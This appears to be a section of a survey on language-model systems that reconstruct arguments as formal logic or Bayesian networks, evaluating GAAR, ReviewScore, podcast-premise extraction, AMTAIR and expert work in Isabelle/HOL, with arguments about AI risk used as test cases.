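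A human expert judged 207 of 209 sampled translations into logic (99%) correct. It is unclear whether each sample was a sentence or a whole argument. If each was a sentence and errors were independent, about 92% of nine-sentence arguments would be fully correct. If each was a whole argument, the figure is 99%. Both figures are far above the 57% that o3-mini's better score would imply.

The main reason is probably that the model translated premises that a model had already rewritten for this purpose. These premises are explicit, and many have an "if … then" structure. GAAR therefore moves most of the difficulty to the step from prose to premises, which only another model checks. When comparing two reconstructions, the expert agreed with that model's choice 89.5% of the time.

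One of the paper's examples is the argument that society should allow abortion because it allows contraception, which also prevents the development of a potential human being. The model's first draft added a general rule that if two practices both have the morally relevant property of preventing such development, and we allow one, we should allow the other. The solver found the argument valid, but the judge rejected it because the rule would also cover abstinence, which the author clearly did not have in mind. The draft also used a single predicate for "we allow" and "we should allow".

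The second draft replaced the general rule with two narrower premises:

(Prevents(contraception) ∧ Prevents(abortion)) → Similar(contraception, abortion)

(Similar(contraception, abortion) ∧ Allow(contraception)) → ShouldAllow(abortion)

The judge accepted this version, but its two premises together amount to little more than the bridging premise, "if the stated premises are true, the conclusion is true". The first step had flagged the text for a false equivalence, yet the final version is still valid. It also omits the author's remark that the analogy is even closer for the morning-after pill.

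For arguments from evidence, analogy or the best explanation, the prompt instructs the model to add a premise that connects the evidence to the conclusion. The solver then has nothing of substance to check. Many arguments about AI risk are of these kinds because they rely on trends, historical precedents and comparisons with other technologies.

### Criticisms in peer reviews

*ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes the older system, which was built to detect peer reviews that criticise a paper on false premises. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reconstructed the 422 criticisms that gave reasons in reviews of 40 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. When the researchers only prompted a model, most of the reconstructions were not both valid and faithful, so they added a solver and a judge, with up to ten rounds of revision. The solver also rejected circular arguments, which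 the axioms GPT-5 added in the study by Kim and colleagues would have produced.

Every reconstruction was valid, and human annotators rated their faithfulness 4.5 out of 5 on average. The same system did badly on the general debates, often by turning an argument from evidence into a strict deduction. Good results on one kind of argument may therefore not carry over to another, so GAAR's results may not carry over to arguments about AI risk.

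The study also tested whether models can judge the premises when given a list of them. Fifteen graduate students spent 244 hours annotating the reviews, which included rating 1,748 premises for accuracy. Eight models then judged the same review points, including questions and criticisms without reasons. Their F1 scores were between 0.4 and 0.5. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was between 0.3 and 0.4. Agreement was higher when the models rated each premise than when they rated a criticism as a whole, which is a point in favour of reconstruction.

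The reviewers' premises were mostly about a paper that the models could read. No comparable document exists for checking a premise about what AI systems will do in a hundred years.

### Premises from podcast interviews about AI

The study by Koçak and colleagues is closer in subject but involves no formal logic. It uses interviews from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. DeepSeek and Claude models summarised each guest's views on the risks and effects of AI and extracted the conclusions and premises, and GPT-4.1 combined the results. The system labels each premise as explicit or implicit, and as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement.

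The reasoning for 76% of the conclusions included at least one implicit premise. Only 5% of forecasts were implicit, compared with 32% of causal claims, 40% of definitions and 43% of value judgements. Speakers therefore often leave out the definitions that a translator needs for the vocabulary.

Two reviewers checked 200 extracted chains of reasoning, accepted 196 without reservation and found nothing invented. In an earlier round with older output, they were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains and noticed missing arguments. They compared the chains with summaries of the interviews, so the result does not cover any mistakes the models made in summarising. Nobody tested whether the premises entail the conclusions, and the symbol that links them can mean either "leads to" or "entails".

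A prover would expose a gap in one of the examples. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concludes that permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible to guarantee, and the system found eight premises for this conclusion. One is that guaranteed safety would require extremely complex software with no bugs for a hundred years or more. Another, which the system supplied, is that nobody has ever created such software and kept it free of bugs. A prover could not derive the conclusion from these two premises, because something may be possible even if nobody has done it.

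Two other premises come close to a proof. AI systems will eventually modify themselves, and no guarantee about a self-modifying system can last:

∀x (AI(x) → SelfModifying(x))

∀x (SelfModifying(x) → ¬Guaranteed(x))

Therefore: ∀x (AI(x) → ¬Guaranteed(x))

This has the same form as the argument about squares and shapes. GAAR's solver would then remove the other six premises as unnecessary, including a comparison with perpetual motion machines that Yampolskiy repeats in the conclusion. The result might suit a reader who wants to know what the argument depends on, but it would not be a faithful account of why Yampolskiy believes the conclusion.

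Koçak and colleagues also compared optimists with pessimists to find where their reasoning conflicts. On existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements were about causal claims, 26% were about forecasts, and 19% were about current or past facts. The two most common kinds are awkward to express in first-order logic. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that breakthroughs will spread quickly and so prevent anyone from gaining a lasting advantage. The formula "if breakthroughs spread quickly, nobody gains a lasting advantage" would be true even if nobody gained one for some unrelated reason, so it leaves out LeCun's claim that the spread of breakthroughs prevents a lasting advantage.

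### Probabilistic models instead of proofs

Some researchers have concluded that arguments about AI risk need probabilities rather than proofs. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a map of the main hypotheses and disagreements, built by hand from a literature review and conversations with experts. Meyer tried to automate this work with a system called AMTAIR in a master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025).

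AMTAIR produces a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a claim and each arrow is a direct influence. Each claim has a table that gives its probability for every combination of true and false among the claims that influence it. A language model first extracts the claims and arrows from a text. A program then generates a question for each probability in the tables, and the model answers it from the text or by estimation. A claim influenced by three others needs eight probabilities, and few authors state that many.

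The main test case was a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power. According to *AMTAIR*, the chapter on the system's design, the resulting graph had 23 claims and 29 arrows. Another chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, lists six main premises with probabilities of 0.80, 0.95, 0.40, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.65. It puts the total risk of catastrophe at about 5%, although these figures multiply to 6.4%. Plain first-order statements carry no probabilities, so the same premises written that way would imply that the catastrophe is certain.

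Translations that use probabilities can still contain the familiar errors. Meyer illustrates the extraction step with a passage in which developing artificial general intelligence leads to an intelligence explosion, which leads to power-seeking behaviour. In the passage, this behaviour threatens humanity "without solved alignment", meaning if nobody has found a way to give AI systems suitable goals. The extracted structure has an arrow from each stage to the next but omits the condition about alignment, so its claim is stronger than the passage's.

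There is little evidence about AMTAIR's accuracy. Two people with experience in formal logic independently modelled a different paper on AI risk. Each took four to six hours, while AMTAIR processed the same paper in under two minutes. The two modellers agreed almost completely on the main claims and arrows, but their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. Meyer leaves a systematic comparison to future work, so the 70–80% structural accuracy mentioned in the thesis is a guess at what would be useful, not a measurement. Meyer also writes in the *Discussion* chapter that extraction often fails because of a real ambiguity in the text that human readers had missed.

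### What the work looks like when experts do it

*Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2020) formalizes part of the debate about whether the uncertain dangers of climate engineering, large-scale intervention in the Earth's climate to counter global warming, make it wrong. This debate resembles the one about AI risk. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller worked by hand in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which uses higher-order logic, a language more expressive than first-order logic that can also quantify over properties. They started from a published map of the debate that already separated the arguments and showed which ones support or attack each other.

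Even the simplest argument was incomplete. Its premise is that deploying climate engineering is morally wrong, and its conclusion is that deployment is not desirable. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller treated each sentence as a unit and added the missing link:

CEisWrong → CEisNotDesirable

They then used one tool to confirm that the formulas can all be true together and another to prove the conclusion. Experts therefore use bridging premises too, but this one is written out, labelled as implicit, and open to challenge.

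The next argument is that climate engineering has no safe exit, because a sudden stop would bring catastrophic climate change. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added a premise and a conclusion that the text leaves unstated. The premise is that a sudden stop is a real possibility, and the conclusion is that climate engineering could cause a catastrophe. Treating sentences as plain true-or-false units was no longer enough, so they switched to a logic that distinguishes what is possible from what is actually the case. Many claims about AI risk need the same distinction, since "AI could destroy humanity" is much weaker than "AI will destroy humanity".

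They describe the work as a cycle of formalizing an argument, testing it, revising the premises or even the map of the debate, and testing again. Throughout, they assume that each argument is valid unless there is good evidence against it, and look for the smallest consistent set of premises that makes it valid. This is reasonable when the aim is to understand an argument at its strongest, but it also means a successful proof is partly a result of the method and does not show that the original text was valid.

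Lean can check AI-written mathematical proofs against fixed definitions that mathematicians share, but nobody has agreed on definitions of "extremely powerful" or "destroy humanity". Translation is hard even with fixed definitions. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 327 items from a logic textbook. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.7, formalized only 20.3% correctly by a strict standard that rejects some acceptable answers.
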